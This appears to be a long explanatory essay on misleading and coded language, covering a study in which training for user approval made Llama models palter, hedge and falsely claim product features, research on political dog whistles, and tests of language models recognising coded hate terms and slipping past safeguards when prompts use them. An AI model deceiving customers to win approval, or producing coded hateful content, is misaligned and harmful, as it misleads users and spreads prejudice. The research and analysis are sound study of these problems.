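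Admitting uncertainty protected speakers at least as well as hinting did. In the first experiment by Mazzarella et al., when one colleague was sure of the false message and the other said he wasn't, 31 of 37 readers preferred to trust the unsure one, and 27 of 37 chose to punish the confident one. But those readers had learned that the message was false. Someone who rates a chatbot's answer may never find out whether it is true, and can easily prefer a confident or pleasantly vague answer to "I don't know."

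### What happened when a model learned from approval

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied how training on such ratings affects a model's honesty. The title refers to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech produced without regard for whether it is true. They looked for four forms: paltering, weasel words, empty rhetoric (fluent text with no substance) and unverified claims (confident assertions without evidence).

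One of their tests, BullshitEval, has 2,400 scenarios. It puts 100 AI assistants, such as financial advisers and estate agents, into four versions of their situation and asks six kinds of question in each version. In one scenario, the assistant has to sell a used car whose engine misfires. GPT-4o-mini mentioned the misfires but added that they "may be an easy fix for someone handy with cars."

The other main test, Marketplace, consists of 1,200 shopping scenarios. A customer sees three products and their prices and asks for one with a particular feature. The assistant also sees a table of the products' features. Liang and colleagues varied whether the table listed the cheapest product as having the feature, listed it as lacking the feature, or left that entry blank. The customer would be most pleased to get the feature at the lowest price, so "yes" is a tempting answer whatever the table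 shows.

They tested two small models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, on these cases before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback aimed at user satisfaction. Another language model labelled each answer as a claim that the product had the feature, a denial, or uncertain. The table shows the share of answers labelled as claims that the product had the feature.

| What the assistant knew | Llama-3-8b before | Llama-3-8b after | Llama-2-7b before | Llama-2-7b after |
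|---|---|---|---|---|
| The product had the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% | 22.3% | 79.1% |
| The product lacked the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% | 18.8% | 70.9% |

The lower two rows show unfounded and false claims that aren't deniable. In one case, the trained model told a customer that all three microwaves had a quick-start button, although the table had no entry for the cheapest one. A customer who bought that microwave and found no button could quote the sentence back to the shop.

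The training might simply have confused the models about the facts. To check, Liang and colleagues compared what a model claimed with what it appeared to believe. They asked it separately, as a multiple-choice question, whether the product had the feature, and took the probability it gave to "yes" as its belief, *p*. They then calculated a Bullshit Index:

*BI* = 1 − |*r*|, where *r* = [(*μ*₁ − *μ*₀) / *σ*] × √(*q*(1 − *q*)).

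Here *μ*₁ is the average belief behind the model's positive claims, and *μ*₀ is the average belief behind its negative ones. *σ* is the standard deviation of all the beliefs, *q* is the share of claims that are positive, and *r* is the correlation between belief and claim.

Suppose the model gives two of four products a 0.9 chance of having the feature and the other two a 0.1 chance. If it says yes to the likely pair and no to the unlikely pair, *r* is 1 and the index is 0. If it also says yes to one of the unlikely products, *r* falls to about 0.58 and the index rises to 0.42. If it says yes to one product from each pair and no to the rest, its claims are uncorrelated with its beliefs and the index is 1. A model that reversed every answer would also score 0, because *r* would be −1, so a low index can mean consistent lying. A model that said yes every time would have no index, because *μ*₀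 would be undefined.

After the training, the index rose by 0.285. This suggests that the models had mainly stopped reporting the facts faithfully, rather than lost track of them, though Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the probability of a one-word answer may be a poor measure of belief. Their figures for larger models need care, because they give GPT-4o-mini an index of 0.952 on BullshitEval but a correlation of −0.48, which would make the index 0.52. A correlation of −0.048 would fit, so the decimal point is probably misplaced.

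### The deniable forms

The index can't detect paltering, because a model can mislead while making only claims that match its beliefs. To identify the deniable forms, Liang and colleagues relied on an LLM judge, a language model that labelled each answer according to written definitions.

One answer that they class as paltering went to a customer who needed a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, which traps fine dust. Before the training, Llama-3-8b named the two models that had one and said that the cheaper one cost $302. Afterwards, it recommended a $268 machine as the cheapest "that may meet your requirement" and praised its cord because the customer wouldn't have to worry about a battery. It didn't mention that the product table had no entry for that machine's filter. The shop could later say, accurately, that the assistant had promised nothing. The sale depends on the customer not noticing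 what the answer leaves out, so this isn't insinuation.

After the training, paltering in Marketplace rose by 57.8% and weasel words by 26.8%. The increases were much smaller on BullshitEval (7.9% for paltering and 9.9% for weasel words) and on a set of political questions (4.1% and 9.8%).

Paltering also did more damage after the training. Liang and colleagues estimated how much each form reduced the value customers got from their purchases, holding the other forms fixed. The estimated loss from paltering grew from 0.49 to 0.89 on their scale, which made it the most harmful of the four forms. The loss from unverified claims stayed about the same, and the small loss from weasel words disappeared.

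Weasel words were the most common form on political questions in all five models that Liang and colleagues compared. The judge found them in 36% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to requests for a political opinion, and in 83% of GPT-4o-mini's. GPT-4o-mini's figure was 91% on questions that raised conspiracy theories in bad faith. Some models also paltered (misled with true statements) more often when the questions came with a left-wing or right-wing viewpoint attached, with Llama-3.3-70b rising from 0% to 19%.

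The 83% figure can include careful answers as well as evasive ones, because the judge's instructions list "some", "many", "might" and "could" as signs of weasel words, and a careful answer about a disputed policy may need all four. People also disagreed about how to apply these labels. Liang and colleagues recruited 1,200 participants to label answers from 30 scenarios, with ten people judging each answer for each form. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.18 for empty rhetoric and for unverified claims, 0.11 for paltering and 0.03 for weasel words.

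The judge matched the majority of raters on 70% of answers for paltering and 83% for weasel words. It also matched them on every answer where at least 80% of the raters agreed, which is reassuring about the obvious cases. For the other answers, the majority view is a weak standard because the ten raters barely agreed. In a second study, 300 people read the judge's reasoning first and mostly accepted its labels, but Liang and colleagues point out that the reasoning probably swayed them.

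The comparison before and after training is more reliable than the absolute figures, because the same judge labelled both sets of answers. The judge could still have mistaken a rise in honest hedging for a rise in weasel words, but the Marketplace results are evidence against that, because Llama-3-8b admitted ignorance less often after training even as its vague wording became more common. When the table had no entry for the feature, the model left the matter uncertain in 62.3% of its answers before training and 9.7% afterwards.

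### Approval as a rival to imitation

The training increased paltering and weasel words by rewarding answers that satisfied users, and it didn't need a forum or any other community whose manner the model could copy. An evaluator who finds such wording in a chatbot's answers therefore can't conclude that the chatbot picked it up from a source community.

Instructions can have a similar effect without further training. When Liang and colleagues told several models to serve both the user and an institution with its own commercial interests, all four forms became more common. Paltering rose by 9.7% in GPT-4o-mini, and weasel words rose by 13.9% in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Asking the models to reason before answering also increased paltering, but it made weasel words rarer in most of them.

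It is uncertain how far the training result applies to current systems. Only the two Llama models, released in 2023 and 2024, were compared before and after the training, and they have just 7 and 8 billion weights. Developers can also reward things other than a user's immediate satisfaction. For example, a rater who knew what was in the feature table would have had good reason to mark down the answer about the vacuum cleaner.

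Arguably, the phrasing itself must still come from human text, because rewards don't contain any sentences and a model can only be rewarded for something it already writes now and then. After the training, Llama-2-7b wrote to a customer who wanted an OLED television that two sets "could potentially deliver superior picture quality with deeper blacks." That is the language of advertisements, and the model presumably learned it from them. The hedges also existed before the training. Llama-3-8b had already recommended a television to a customer who needed HDR, a display feature, because the set's 4K resolution "is often associated with HDR", but it also wrote that it wasn't certain and suggested checking the specifications. After the training, it called two of the sets "likely to have HDR capability" and dropped the advice to check.

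The reply is right about the phrases, but it doesn't explain why the model started using them so much more. The model may have already known how to use phrases like "may" and "many customers", and then learned which sentences close a sale. The reply also doesn't identify a particular community as the source, because advertisers, politicians and cautious scientists all use such words.

Rewards are a less convincing explanation for coded words. A model could learn "may" from almost any collection of text, but raters who had never heard of Dan's code couldn't teach it the second meaning of "tourists", however often they rewarded posts that used the word.

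## How dog whistles carry two meanings

In his 2003 State of the Union speech, President George W. Bush told Americans that there was "wonder-working power" in their goodness, idealism and faith. Most listeners heard an ordinary compliment, but many conservative Christians recognised the phrase from the hymn "There Is Power in the Blood", which is about the power of Christ. Saul (2018), in *Dogwhistles, Political Manipulation, and Philosophy of Language*, suggests that they might have translated the phrase to mean that Christ's power was at work in the American people, although some Christians have told Saul that this would be heresy. Saul also suggests that they might simply have concluded that Bush talked the way they did and was one of them.

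### Overt codes and covert effects

Saul calls Bush's phrase an overt dog whistle, because its intended audience knows it is getting a message. The linguist Kimberly Witten defines an overt dog whistle as an utterance that the speaker designs to have two plausible interpretations. One is a private message for part of the audience, hidden so that everyone else is unaware of it. This definition also covers Dan's "tourists" and jokes for parents in children's cartoons.

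Some overt dog whistles are better hidden than others. Bush also made a point of opposing *Dred Scott*, the 1857 Supreme Court decision that no black person could be a US citizen. Opponents of abortion often compare that decision with *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that then protected abortion rights, so they understood that he wanted to see *Roe* overturned. Other viewers were baffled that a modern politician would bother to come out against slavery, whereas "wonder-working power" did not seem odd to outsiders.

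A covert dog whistle works on people who don't notice it. Saul's main example is an advertisement from George H. W. Bush's 1988 presidential campaign against Michael Dukakis, the governor of Massachusetts. It told the story of Willie Horton, a prisoner who attacked a couple in their home while on leave under a programme that Dukakis supported. The advertisement never mentioned race, but it showed a photograph of Horton, who was black. The political scientist Tali Mendelberg found that racially resentful voters were more likely to favour Bush the more they saw of it. Racial resentment here means holding beliefs such as that black Americans no longer face much discrimination and have got more than they deserve. The advertisement connected voters' existing resentment to their choice of president without making them more resentful, and the connection began to weaken once Jesse Jackson publicly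 called the advertisement racist.

Insiders have to recognise an overt dog whistle for it to work, but a covert one fails if its targets notice it. Grice's account of implicature requires hearers to recognise what the speaker intends, so it can't explain the covert kind. Saul compares covert dog whistles to deception, which also fails when people see through it. In *Dogwhistles* (Oxford University Press, 2024), she gives the two kinds the clearer names "overt code" and "covert effect".

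### Experiments on voters

So much happens during a presidential campaign that Mendelberg's data alone can't show that the advertisement changed anyone's vote, but experiments can isolate the effect of a single phrase. The political scientists Jon Hurwitz and Mark Peffley asked people whether they would rather spend public money on new prisons for "violent criminals" or on antipoverty programmes. For a randomly chosen group, the question said "violent inner city criminals" instead. People's racial attitudes were related to their answers only when the question included "inner city". Those words made people who held negative stereotypes of black Americans and thought the justice system fair more likely to choose prisons, and people with the opposite views less likely to.

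*Code words in political discourse* (Khoo, 2017) describes an experiment by Ismail White that compared coded and explicit references to race. Participants read an invented news story in which a Democratic congressman defended food stamps as a safety net. Depending on the version, he said that they helped "African American", "inner city", "poor" or "American" families. Among white participants, racial prejudice became a significantly stronger predictor of opposition only in the "inner city" version. In that version, the most prejudiced participants were less than half as supportive of more spending as the least prejudiced. Naming African Americans didn't have this effect, perhaps because it put readers on their guard.

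Religious codes let researchers test insiders and outsiders separately. In an experiment that Khoo cites, people watched a fictitious candidate for Congress give a short speech about compassion. Depending on the version, the last sentence contained the coded phrase "wonder-working power", which Bush had used, or an openly religious phrase, or no religious language. One audience was a national sample of Pentecostals, and the main analysis used those who knew the coded phrase. The other audience was religiously diverse and didn't know the phrase's religious meaning. The table shows average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

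| Last sentence of the speech | Insiders' first impression | Insiders' likelihood of voting for him | Outsiders' first impression | Outsiders' likelihood of voting for him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Wonder-working power" | 3.94 | 3.51 | 3.61 | 3.21 |
| Openly religious | 3.73 | 3.42 | 3.44 | 3.03 |
| No religious language | 3.47 | 3.27 | 3.66 | 3.35 |

The code improved insiders' first impression of the candidate by almost half a point and hurt the candidate little among outsiders, who disliked the openly religious version more than the coded one. It had a weaker effect on insiders' voting intentions, where the differences narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (*p* = 0.06) and clearly missed it (*p* = 0.14) when the analysis included Pentecostals who hadn't recognised the phrase.

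Religious language can also work as a racial signal. Wilkins and Al-Kire had Christians read an interview in which a politician expressed concern about bias against Christians. White Christians thought this politician was more willing to fight for white people than a politician in a comparison interview was. Both black and white Christians found the message less offensive than open concern about anti-white bias. The results were the same whether participants thought the politician was conservative or liberal.

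The evidence that a code works better than plain speech is mixed. In 2006 Gregory Huber and John Lapinski reported two experiments with more than 6,300 people, in which coded racial appeals were no better than explicit ones at making racial resentment affect people's opinions. O'Donnell (2020), in *When Code Words Aren't Coded*, points out that politicians have recently succeeded with openly racist appeals, which theories of coded speech don't explain. Saul had expected many voters to reject a racial appeal if they recognised it as one, but was no longer convinced of this after Donald Trump's election. It seems fairly safe to conclude that a phrase like "inner city" can make racial attitudes affect a decision, but not that politicians always need a code to do this.

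### Speakers who don't know the code

The Horton advertisement originally ran only briefly and in a small area. Most people saw it because news programmes kept replaying it in reports on crime or negative campaigning. Many of the reporters did not want to stir up racial feeling, but they spread the advertisement's effect much further than the campaign had. Saul calls such repetitions "amplifier dogwhistles", a type of unintentional dog whistle in which someone unwittingly uses words or images that others use deliberately, and produces the same effect.

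People can also use overt codes without knowing it. Saul imagines a left-wing candidate who hears an opponent condemn *Dred Scott* and worries that silence might look like support for slavery. The candidate condemns the decision too, and so unknowingly tells opponents of abortion that they have a new ally. Some unintentional dog whistles may have arisen without anyone planning them. Saul mentions a suggestion that sports commentators' use of "crafty" signals that a player is white.

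Saul rejects the idea that whoever devised a dog whistle is the real speaker each time someone repeats it, because that lets the repeaters off too easily. Saul holds that the reporters weren't responsible for the original advertisement, but were speakers in their own right and should have paid attention to the effects of what they broadcast.

A language model can produce an unintentional dog whistle whether or not it has intentions. If a chatbot trained on thousands of news reports about "inner city crime" uses the phrase in a summary of prison policy, the phrase might affect readers in much the same way as Hurwitz and Peffley's question did. This is an extrapolation, since their participants were answering a survey, but nothing in the experiment depended on the questioner having a motive. A chatbot may also repeat the phrase to many readers, as the news programmes repeated the advertisement.

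### Where the second meaning comes from

One explanation is that a dog whistle has a second meaning by convention, just as "bat" can mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment. Khoo's test of "inner city" counts against this. Someone can call Smith a funny man who isn't humorous without contradiction, because "funny" can also mean strange. But it is contradictory to call Smith an inner city pastor who comes from the suburbs and lives and works there. If "inner city" could also mean "poor and African American", that description would make sense.

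The philosopher Jason Stanley proposes a subtler convention, in which a speaker who uses the phrase takes its racial meaning for granted. Someone who says "John stopped smoking" takes for granted that he used to smoke, and can't add that he never did without contradiction. Khoo replies that a speaker can say without contradiction that food stamps help many inner city families, most of whom are white, though the claim may be false. Saul adds that such words don't carry the same message every time. For example, a black speaker would hardly be suggesting that black people are lazy if he told a sympathetic audience that his mother was on welfare while she took the engineering degree that lifted the family out of poverty.

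"Cosmopolitan" gives a less clear result. In 2019 Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said that the "cosmopolitan elite" looked down on the affections that once bound the nation together. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (2023) uses the word to illustrate how a speech can convey "Jewish" to some listeners. Most people see no contradiction in "a cosmopolitan Methodist", so the word doesn't mean "Jewish" to them. But Soviet newspapers attacked Jewish intellectuals as "rootless cosmopolitans" in the late 1940s, and a group that knows this history could have its own convention of using the word that way. Khoo's tests rely on the judgement of ordinary speakers, so they can't rule out a convention that only insiders know. On Dan's forum, for example, "the tourists have lived here for twenty years" sounds absurd to an outsider but makes sense to a regular, as it would if "tourists" had a second meaning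 there.

Khoo's own explanation is that hearers infer the second meaning from what they already believe. The Philosophers' Magazine illustrates this kind of inference with a speaker who says only that John went out in the rain without an umbrella. A listener who believes that anyone who does this gets wet will conclude that John got wet. Similarly, when a politician says that a programme will mainly benefit the inner city, a hearer who believes that mostly poor African Americans live there will conclude that it will mainly benefit poor African Americans. The politician can deny having said anything about race, and the hearer can claim to oppose the programme for economic reasons. Hearers can make this inference even if the politician has no idea what they believe.

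This account explains "inner city" well, but it has two problems. If only the inference mattered, the congressman's "African American families" should have provoked at least as much opposition, because readers wouldn't have to infer that he meant race. Khoo therefore adds that people want to avoid seeming racist, even to themselves, and that the code word lets them cite another reason. The account also implies that "densely populated, high crime, urban areas" should work as well as "inner city", since it describes much the same places. Khoo doesn't know whether it would, but suggests that people may hold a belief about a place when they think of it under one name and not under another. "Cosmopolitan" raises the same problem. Someone who believes that the cosmopolitan elite is largely Jewish can infer that Hawley was talking about Jews, but "well-travelled professionals" probably wouldn't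 have the same effect.

The phrase "inner city" may instead bring race to mind by association, without any inference. To test this, Khoo suggests having the congressman say that his colleagues like to talk about the "inner city" to scare voters, and then defend food stamps for families in general. If the phrase works by association, prejudice should still influence readers' answers, because they have seen it. Prejudice shouldn't influence their answers if they are drawing an inference, because he hasn't said that inner city families will benefit.

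The linguists Robert Henderson and Elin McCready start from the speaker's social identity. In their account, which they develop using game theory, insiders pick up what kind of person is talking and use that to work out what the words mean, while outsiders get only the plain message. A simplified version uses Bayes' rule. Let *p* be the share of politicians who hold a conspiracy theory about Jews, and let *a* and *b* be the chances that a believer and a non-believer will say "cosmopolitan elite" in a given speech. The chance that a politician who says it is a believer is then

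*pa* / [*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*].

If 10% of speakers are believers, and the phrase is used by 30% of believers but only 3% of other speakers, then hearing it raises the chance that the speaker is a believer from 10% to about 53%. A listener who doesn't know that believers favour the phrase will assume that both groups use it equally often, and so will learn nothing from it about the speaker's beliefs.

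This fits "wonder-working power" and probably "cosmopolitan", where insiders learn something about the speaker from the choice of word. It fits "inner city" badly, because White's congressman was a Democrat defending food stamps, so readers had little reason to think he shared their prejudices, and Hurwitz and Peffley's phrase came from a survey question.

No single explanation covers every dog whistle, and each explanation implies that a model would have to learn something different. A model needs the forum's posts, or an explanation of them, to use "tourists" as Dan does. To use "wonder-working power" as a signal, it must learn which writers favour the phrase, and it may well do so by learning to predict text. It can affect readers with "inner city" after learning only the phrase's ordinary meaning, because the readers supply the stereotype.

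### How a code ages

A code becomes more useful as insiders learn it and less useful as outsiders do. *The utility of (political) dogwhistles* describes an idealised life cycle in terms of sensitivity, which is roughly how reliably the intended audience gets the message, and specificity, which is how reliably everyone else misses it. Suppose 100 regulars and 900 outsiders read Dan's posts. He gains one point for each regular who understands "tourists" and loses one for each outsider who does.

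| Stage | Regulars who understand | Outsiders who understand | Dan's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 40 | 9 | 31 |
| Established | 90 | 45 | 45 |
| Widely known | 98 | 540 | −442 |

In the last stage, sensitivity is almost perfect, but specificity has fallen to 40%. Dan's denials also become less convincing, because people who know the code will expect him to know it too. A code can stop being useful after a single campaign. In the 2005 British election, the Conservatives ran on the slogan "Are you thinking what we're thinking?", which critics took as an appeal to hostility towards immigrants. The public debate over the slogan's possible meanings made it less effective as a dog whistle.

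Speakers can replace a code once it stops working. The Republican strategist Lee Atwater said in 1981 that politicians who could no longer use racial slurs had moved on to "forced busing" and "states' rights", and then to even more abstract talk of cutting taxes. A model's training text includes both old and new codes, so a model may use one that insiders have dropped, or fail to recognize one that appeared after its training ended.

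People who want to avoid automatic moderation face a similar trade-off. They disguise their wording so that other people understand it but software doesn't, which is called algospeak. Unlike a dog whistle, algospeak is usually meant to be understood by as many people as possible. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, disguised 20 false statements about COVID-19 in seven ways, at five levels of intensity, to make 700 items. They asked seven language models to judge whether each item contained misinformation and, separately, to recover the original words.

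More disguise generally made the statements harder both to detect and to understand, but code words made them hard to understand well before they made them hard to detect. With a single code word in a sentence, GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, recovered the original in only about 40% of cases. On average, it took 2.7 code words before the same model failed to flag half of the statements, possibly because the rest of the sentence still revealed the topic. Fillies and colleagues expect people with more shared background to understand more heavily disguised statements, which would explain why code words suit a close-knit forum better than a public campaign. They used models in place of human readers, though, so the exact figures may not apply to people.

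### Writing under a censor

The nineteenth-century Russian satirist Mikhail Saltykov-Shchedrin criticized his society in a way he hoped the tsar's censors would miss. He called the method Aesopian, after Aesop's fables. Writers under Soviet rule used it too, hiding criticism of the regime in allegories and hints that their readers knew how to interpret.

Aesopian writing fully meets Witten's definition of a dog whistle because it has two plausible interpretations, one of them a private message that the author conceals from part of the audience. The philosopher Carlos Santana would exclude it by reserving the term for double meanings that do harm, for example to disadvantaged groups. That matches how most people use the word, but it means nobody can identify a dog whistle without first judging it morally. It seems better to accept that the technique is the same and judge its uses separately.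 Fus Holmedal (2026) discusses the claim that people should use plausible deniability for good ends as well as resist its use in manipulation.

The satirist and the politician want different things from the people who miss the message. Saltykov-Shchedrin only wanted the censor to leave him alone, while the politician needs the outsiders' support and gets it by hiding the message from them. Robert Goodin and Michael Saward, two political theorists whose argument Saul discusses, imagine a party that wins half its votes by hinting at racist policies and the other half from people who missed the hint and would have been appalled by it. They argue that the party has won the right to govern but has no mandate either to pursue those policies or to reject them. Saul goes further and says that if people voted on that issue alone, the party's right to govern is doubtful as well.

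### When the accusation is wrong

Tillyris (2023), in *Dog whistling and democracy*, observes that people constantly denounce dog whistling, but it isn't clear what they mean by it. An accuser may mean that a phrase has a certain effect, or that the speaker intended that effect. Critics often infer the intention from the wording alone. Experiments like White's can support a claim about effects, but they can't show what a particular politician intended. Quaranto, in *Dog Whistles, Covertly Coded Speech, and the Practices that Enable Them*, asks whether dog whistling requires intention.

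In 2014 the Republican congressman Paul Ryan spoke of a "tailspin of culture, in our inner cities in particular", with generations of men not working. Barbara Lee, a Democratic congresswoman, called this a thinly veiled racial attack. Ryan answered that it had nothing to do with race and that he was also talking about rural poverty. Khoo thinks Ryan was clearly appealing to people who believe that welfare makes black men dependent. Ryan's denial is awkward because he had singled out inner cities. But on Khoo's theory the phrase would have had the same effect if Ryan had meant only what he said, so the effect is not evidence of his intention.

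The left faces such accusations too. The Anti-Defamation League regards the pro-Palestinian slogan "From the river to the sea" as antisemitic, and some conservative commentators call it a dog whistle for the destruction of Israel. Rashida Tlaib, a Democratic congresswoman, describes it as an aspirational call for freedom, human rights and peaceful coexistence. People chanting it at the same march may mean different things, so classifying the slogan as a dog whistle or not wouldn't establish what any one of them meant.

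Even a phrase that is strong evidence on average will often mislead. In the invented "cosmopolitan elite" example, believers were ten times as likely as other politicians to use the phrase. An accuser who denounced everyone who used it would still be wrong about 47% of the time, because non-believers were much more common.

Similarly, a man on Dan's forum who lives beside the coach park may join in to complain about tourists, meaning the people who get off the coaches, and the newcomer may well accuse him too.

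## Whether models recognise and produce coded words

In most tests, a language model has to work out the hidden meaning from a single term or sentence, whereas the newcomer on Dan's forum can also read the other posts.

### A glossary and GPT-3

*From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns*, by Julia Mendelsohn and colleagues, presents a glossary of 340 English dog whistles, mostly American, compiled from academic papers, news reports, blogs and wikis. Each entry gives the hidden meaning, the kind of person who uses the term, and at least one real example. Antisemitic, racist and transphobic terms are the most common, with more than 70 entries each. The glossary separates the formal language of politicians, such as "family values", from informal terms that started online.

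They then asked GPT-3, an OpenAI model that predates ChatGPT, what the terms meant. When the prompt didn't explain what a dog whistle is or hint at a secret, GPT-3 gave the hidden meaning in only 8.5% of its answers. Adding "secretly" raised this to 29.6%, adding a definition of dog whistles raised it to 43.7%, and adding both raised it to 54.3%. Across all the prompts, GPT-3 gave the hidden meaning at least once for 80.3% of the terms, so it evidently had information that a plain question didn't bring out. This is unsurprising, since the normal answer to "What does 'cosmopolitan' mean?" is "worldly".

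GPT-3 gave the hidden meaning in 56.0% of its answers for formal terms and 29.4% for informal ones. It did worst with transphobic terms. Mendelsohn and colleagues suggest that it may have learned the meanings from posts by people who use the codes or from articles that expose them. The higher rate for formal terms fits the second explanation slightly better, because journalists write more about politicians' codes than about forum slang, but GPT-3 may just have seen the formal terms more often.

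In a small follow-up, they gave GPT-4 several real messages and told it to find the dog whistle in each. It correctly explained "cosmopolitan elite" and "inner city". On "did you see Kyle?", which sounds like the Nazi slogan "Sieg Heil", it detected white supremacy but picked out the wrong words and invented an explanation. Because the instruction said that each message contained a dog whistle, the test couldn't show whether GPT-4 would wrongly find one in a harmless message. Such errors would matter to anyone using the glossary. Most of its terms, such as "bankers", which people mostly use literally, have harmless meanings that may well be more common.

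The last experiment tested Perspective API, a Google service that scores how likely a reader is to find a text toxic. Mendelsohn and colleagues made 7,665 sentences by filling the gap in 237 hateful templates with an ordinary name for a group, a slur or a dog whistle. Sentences with dog whistles scored lowest, although the rest of the wording was just as hateful. Slurs also scored lower on average than ordinary group names. The service may not have recognised that some of the slurs referred to people, in which case dog whistles are just one example of a broader problem with unfamiliar words.

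### Slang from two extremist forums

A glossary built from news reports contains codes that outsiders have already noticed. To get closer to what insiders write, de Kock, Talat and colleagues collected 19.4 million posts for *IYKYK* (2025) from the white supremacist forum Stormfront and the misogynist forum Incels. A statistical method selected 3,050 candidate words from each forum. Doctoral researchers who specialise in these groups then picked the words that would make them suspect a writer belonged to the group, accepting 1,401 from Incels and 399 from Stormfront. Many of these are invented words rather than dog whistles, so an outsider would at least notice that they needed decoding.

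Seven models from 2023 and 2024 sorted the same words. de Kock and colleagues scored them with F1, which combines precision (*P*), the share of flagged words that really are in-group language, with recall (*R*), the share of in-group words that the model flags:

*F*₁ = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

Llama-3.3, a model from Meta with 70 billion weights, did best on both forums, scoring 80.0% on Incels and 64.4% on Stormfront. Part of this gap comes from the word lists. A model that flagged every candidate would score about 63% on Incels, where nearly half the candidates were in-group words, but about 23% on Stormfront, where 13% were. Llama-3.3 beat that baseline by more on Stormfront. The Incels words are also easier to spot, because 570 of them contain a recurring element such as "cel", "maxx" or "pill". Without those words, the best score on Incels falls to 71.0%.

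Spotting a coded word is easier than explaining it. When Llama-3.3 translated an Incels post into plain English, it rendered "roping", which means suicide, as forming romantic relationships. In a systematic test, the model defined 300 words from each forum, and the specialists judged its definitions. With almost no context, it defined 44.7% of the Incels words correctly. When the prompt named the forum, described its ideology and included ten posts containing the word, the figure rose to 90.3%. The figure for Stormfront reached 73.5% with ten posts.

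A model can work out much of a community's vocabulary from example posts in its prompt, even if it didn't learn the words in pretraining. Ten posts in which Dan's "tourists" buy houses and join the school board would probably be enough to show what he means. But examples don't always help. Seeing "KLASP" in use doesn't reveal that it stands for a Ku Klux Klan motto, and the ten sample posts for "apache", which the forum uses for a transphobic meme, all happened to be about real helicopters.

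The study also found that further training on forum posts helps, but it tested this on a small classifier called XLM-T, not on the seven chat models. De Kock and colleagues first trained XLM-T to predict missing words in the posts, then to label extremist content. On one task, rating how radical a text was, training on the Incels posts raised its F1 score from 56.9% to 62.1%. The texts it rated were mainly jihadist and far-right, so text from one extremist community evidently helped it rate text from others. The result doesn't show that a chatbot trained on such posts would start to write like them. Developers often remove toxic text before pretraining to keep models from producing it, but de Kock and colleagues point out that this may also make models worse at recognising it.

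### Newer models and other languages

More recent tests suggest that recognition has improved greatly, at least for codes that people have explained publicly. *Who leads?* (Boholm, Rettenegger and colleagues, 2025) mentions a 2024 study by Kruk and colleagues in which several models identified and defined dog whistles with high accuracy. The most detailed recent figures are for Chinese. *New Terms, New Toxicity* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 974 terms that look harmless but have a toxic use. For example, "Android" can mean a person of low status, as opposed to someone who owns an Apple phone, and "failed art student" alludes to Hitler. The table shows how many of 490 toxic sentences containing such terms each system detected.

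| System | Toxic sentences detected |
|---|---|
| Perspective API | 5.9% |
| GPT-4o | 55.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-Max | 85.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 91.8% |

Gemini didn't achieve this by flagging everything. Its overall accuracy implies that it left about 130 of the 134 harmless test sentences unflagged. Those sentences also contained new slang, but apparently mostly terms with no toxic use, such as "yyds" ("forever the best"). If so, the test gives little evidence of whether Gemini would flag someone complaining about an actual Android phone.

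The test also leaves out the most obscure codes. Cui and colleagues counted a term as toxic only if the toxic meaning appeared on the first page of search results, because they wanted terms whose meaning the public had settled on. Dan's "tourists" would fail that requirement. For terms that pass it, looking a word up works about as well as having learned it. The small model Qwen2.5-7B detected 62.1% of the toxic sentences before Cui and colleagues trained it to search the web for unfamiliar terms, and 92.9% afterward, slightly more than Gemini. *Cracking the Code* (2025), a study of hate speech in Chinese and English, divides coded language into six types and reports that telling models about these types consistently improved detection.

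A model that doesn't know a coded word may take it literally. In some French online subcultures, "Suédois" (Swedes) is a sarcastic name for people of North African or Middle Eastern descent. *ToxiFrench* (2025) reports that GPT-4o-mini explained a comment that something was "no more expensive than teachers and Swedes" as a price comparison. A French speaker who didn't know the code would probably have done the same.

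Models may also identify a term as offensive in one language but not in another. In March 2026 the Anti-Defamation League asked GPT-5, Gemini 3 Fast, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.1 questions about the war in Iran, in English and in Persian. One question asked whether recent American behaviour had been "Jewlike". According to ADL's *Lost in Translation*, Gemini's English answers always called the word antisemitic, while its Persian answers rarely did and discussed geopolitics instead. Persian speakers know that the Persian word is derogatory, so it isn't a code. But it is common in everyday Persian, and the ADL suggests that Persian text contains less explicit discussion of antisemitism for models to learn from. If so, a model's ability to identify a slur depends on text that discusses the slur as well as text that uses it. The ADL didn't examine any training data, so this explanation is a guess.

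### Asking models to write about coded terms

GPT-3 could not only recognise codes but also supply them when asked for examples. Its lists included only 12.9% of the informal terms in Mendelsohn's glossary, compared with 69.4% of the formal ones, and they don't show that it could use the terms in a sentence.

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Hear the Dogwhistle?*, studied what models write when a request contains a coded term. They built their test, DogBench, from 50 templates, each with a gap for a noun phrase. Some are for role-play, such as hosting a programme about the term, and others are for opinions, humour or stories. A template may call for support, opposition or neither. Typical examples are "Write an editorial supporting" the term and "Create a joke about" it.

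Liu and colleagues filled the gaps in the templates with 223 terms from Mendelsohn's glossary, making 11,150 coded prompts. For comparison, they put 118 openly offensive terms into the same templates, making 5,900 explicit prompts. Ten models answered the prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, judged whether each answer was harmful. On average, 16.70% of the answers to coded prompts were harmful, compared with 3.83% of the answers to explicit ones. The table gives these results by type of request.

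| Type of request | Harmful answers, coded terms | Harmful answers, explicit terms |
|---|---|---|
| Humour | 21.54% | 9.62% |
| Role-play | 17.80% | 2.37% |
| Story | 14.72% | 1.95% |
| Opinion | 11.75% | 0.90% |

Liu and colleagues suggest that models treat harmful jokes as permissible creative writing, but humour didn't draw the most harmful answers from every model. On coded prompts, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the larger of two Llama models all produced more harmful answers in role-play than in humour. Explicit terms drew harmful answers most often in humour, so the ratio between the results for coded and explicit prompts is smallest there.

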